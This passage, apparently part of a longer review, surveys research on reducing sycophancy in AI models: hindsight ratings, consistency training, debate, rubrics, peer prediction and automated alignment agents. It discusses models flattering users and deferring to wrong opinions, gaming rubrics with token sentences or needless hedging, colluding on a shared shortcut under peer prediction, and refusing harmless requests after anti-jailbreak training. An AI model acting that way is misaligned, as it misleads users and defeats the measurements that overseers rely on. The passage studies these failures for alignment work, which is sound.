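| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying because a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second version, even though the first left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The differences in the other rows are large and very unlikely to be chance. But the researchers used replies generated in advance for only ten scenarios, so the results are weaker evidence about shopping in general.

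Learning from hindsight in the shopping task did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On the sycophancy part of TrustLLM, a public set of tests, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the hindsight version scored 0.667, where a lower score means less sycophancy.

An assistant can still exploit outcomes that nobody sees. In the test with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have lost any approval for it. The same problem arises with the rejected job applicants. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the simulated judge everything, which would solve the problem but is rarely possible in real life.

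Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant has no incentive to distort an outcome it can't influence, even if the simulator is inaccurate. But the assistant will still learn to give advice that works in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. If simulated people who ask for a pay rise nearly always get one, training will favour telling people to ask.

For personal advice, even a rating given later may be little more than an opinion. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice made people more certain that they were in the right. Someone who followed such advice and lost a friend might therefore keep blaming the friend and rating the advice highly.

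### Hiding the user's opinion

A model can't defer to an opinion it doesn't know. Tetlock's students considered more sides of an issue when they didn't know their listener's views, and users can put a model in a similar position by asking a question instead of stating a belief. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, 2026) found that changing the input reduced sycophancy more than asking the model "not to be sycophantic".

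Consistency training tries to make a model respond the same way whether or not the user states an opinion. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired plain questions with copies in which the user says they like a particular wrong answer. The model answers the plain question, and training then makes it more likely to give the same response to the copy. A second version of the method instead makes the model's internal activations similar for the two prompts.

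Neither version requires knowing which answer is right, only that the user's preference shouldn't affect it. This is the method's main advantage for questions without an answer key.

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether the second version could work. While the small model Gemma 2 2B processed a question containing an opinion, they overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised this only to 65%. Training on activations brought the same model to 64%, less than half of the possible gain.

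The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on plain questions. Training on the model's own responses generally gave better results on both measures than training on responses that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same questions.

All these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that the method works for advice. The method also trains the model to stand by the answer it would have given anyway, even if that answer is wrong or overconfident. Users reveal what they want in many ways besides stating an opinion, such as writing "I've finally finished my novel" before asking for comments. Developers have to think of such hints and write versions of the prompts without them, and a model can go on responding to any they miss.

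### When consistency makes sycophancy worse

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, got much less encouraging results. They tested seven methods, including both of those above, on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately given various faults. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the models also confirmed wrong answers.

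Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Depending on the method, 12 to 42% of runs reduced it. Results for other faults were better, and two methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that appear only under some conditions and strengthens those that are stable.

Some of the seven methods sample several replies and keep the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence in the reply. Africa and Mani prove that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring replies are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 60% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three replies. The chosen reply endorses the mistake 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) if endorsements always score higher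 than corrections, and 22% of the time (0.6³) if they always score lower.

However, further tests suggested that much of the effect came from training models on their own outputs. Selection wasn't the main cause of most of the changes, though selecting and refining replies did contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

The percentages show how many runs moved in each direction, not how far they moved, and a model trained to confirm sums may not resemble an ordinary assistant. But developers usually use consistency training because a model is already sycophantic, so the result is a good reason to remeasure sycophancy afterwards.

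### Opponents and rubrics

A judge who can't check an answer may still be able to follow an argument about it. In debate, two models defend different answers and the judge picks a winner. Each model's reward depends on whether it wins. Honest arguments should win more often if false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how an opponent could help a judge. Suppose, for illustration, that being right adds 1 to the log-odds of winning the judge's support and a persuasive argument adds 2. A judge who hears only a persuasive case for the wrong answer picks the right one 27% of the time. If an equally persuasive opponent argues for the right answer, the two arguments cancel out and the judge picks it 73% of the time.

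Debate therefore protects against persuasion only when the debaters are evenly matched. If the debater defending the wrong answer has an extra point of persuasiveness, the judge does no better than chance. The same happens if the judge can't follow the evidence at all, because being right then gives a debater no advantage. Two debaters who share a misconception won't expose it. If the judge is a user with a known opinion, the debater who defends that opinion starts with an advantage.

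A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain, and the judge scores each item separately. For a question about leaving a job, the items might be whether the reply mentions savings and whether it corrects the user's mistake about notice periods. This makes it harder for a warm tone to raise the whole score. But a model can earn the savings point with one useless sentence, and nothing outside the list affects the score.

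The list can also reward sycophancy, as the grading instructions for social harmony did in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. In one method that Africa and Mani tested, a model scored its own replies against a rubric, and this too increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. But this was a poor test of rubrics, because the model wrote only one reply to each prompt and trained on it regardless of its score.

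### Scoring agreement between models

If no judge is good enough, the score can come from comparing several models' answers. Peer prediction methods score agreement in ways that give no credit for empty answers. Rewarding agreement alone would let models score perfectly by always saying "yes".

A simple version takes the rate at which two models agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which their answers match on different items. Suppose two models judge whether research proposals are sound. Half of the proposals are sound, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Users also call half of the proposals sound, but they are right 60% of the time.

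| First model reports | Second model reports | Match on the same proposal | Match on different proposals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own verdict | Its own verdict | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| "Sound" every time | Its own verdict | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The user's opinion | Its own verdict | 56% | 50% | 0.06 |
| The user's opinion | The user's opinion | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

In the first three rows, honesty gets the highest reward and sycophancy loses most of that reward, even though nobody knows which proposals are sound. The method fails in the last row, where both models can see the user's opinion and repeating it gets a far higher reward than judging honestly. The models can do this without communicating, and any other shared shortcut, such as favouring longer proposals, would work just as well.

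*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It reports that the method resists deception without a judge stronger than the models being judged. Its theorems cover the case where one participant deceives and the others are honest, and it names collusion as an unsolved problem. This is a serious gap, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share many misconceptions.

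*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies a related method, Bayesian Truth Serum, to sycophancy. In its usual form, each participant gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher, so participants can't do well just by guessing the popular view. The method still depends on participants having information of their own.

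### How far to trust expert judges

Without an answer key, developers can measure how often experts agree but not how often they are right. Suppose two equally good experts compare pairs of research proposals and pick the same one 68% of the time. If they do better than chance and their errors are independent, each is right 80% of the time, and a majority of five such experts would be right about 94% of the time, which would make a good training signal. But experts with the same training and the same favourite theories could agree just as often while being wrong much more often, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

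*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of AI safety research involves vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. If AI agents do this research, their results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't.

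Another approach is to judge researchers by the results of their choices. In *TasteVal* (2026), people and AI systems design experiments for the same tasks, and each person has the same computing budget and the same AI model to write the code. The human standard comes from 24 experienced researchers, who first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two attempted each task and the best attempt became the standard, so the standard is probably higher than a typical expert would reach. Testing judgment this way takes far longer than asking for an opinion, and it can't score research whose value only becomes clear years later.

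### Letting AI agents look for remedies

Undetected errors are less of a danger when the target can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues assigned AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

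The best methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to audits of longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat those from 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

The comparison with people was slightly uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours and one attempt to produce a method. The extra test and the audits are better evidence, because an agent that had only found a weakness in the original tests would probably have failed these further checks. But all these checks depend on someone having worked out how to measure the fault. An agent could reduce sycophancy on factual questions this way while leaving flattery in personal advice unchanged or making it worse.

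### When a remedy goes too far

A model can lower its sycophancy score by rejecting more of users' suggestions, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose it accepts 70% of correct suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, and a remedy for sycophancy lowers those rates to 30% and 10%. The table shows how often the model ends up with the right answer when either the user or the model, but not both, was right at first.

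| How often the user is the one who is right | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 66% | 42% |

Measured sycophancy falls from 50% to 10% in every row, but the model is no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Whether the remedy helps depends entirely on the users.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem. In its tests, a user or another source endorsed a wrong answer to questions that models had first answered correctly, and the correct answer to questions they had first got wrong. Models that deferred more to wrong claims also tended to accept more correct ones. The paper concludes that deference to users is partly a general tendency to update on new information, so reducing one is likely to reduce the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*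 (2026) likewise warns that suppressing sycophancy can weaken a model's response to real evidence.

Training data can make this worse. In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, the opinion added to each question was always wrong, so ignoring the user was never a mistake. They acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. They saw something similar when they used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering harmful requests. On one test, the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. A penalty for agreement carries the same risk if developers can't tell which users are right.

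*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained with the paper's method accepted the correction 65 to 80% of the time and also resisted wrong suggestions well. When prompted to reason step by step instead, Llama 2 accepted slightly more corrections than it did with the paper's method, 75.2% against 72.1%, but it also accepted many wrong suggestions. Models that had only learned to be sceptical of users sometimes rejected true information.

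A drop in flattery is therefore not enough to judge a remedy by. *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, October 2026) reported that researchers had curbed chatbots' habit of calling even silly questions excellent. Most users would welcome that, but a model can stop giving compliments without getting better at recognising when a user is right.

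Needless hedging is harder to detect than needless disagreement, because a vague answer is rarely wrong. A rubric that gives a point for acknowledging uncertainty rewards every reply with a disclaimer, even when the model could answer with confidence. A judge who penalizes confident mistakes but not vagueness also encourages needless hedging. Developers can test for it on questions with known answers by checking whether the model hedges more on those it gets wrong. However, they can't be sure that the model hedges as sensibly on questions with no checkable answer, such as whether someone should leave a job.
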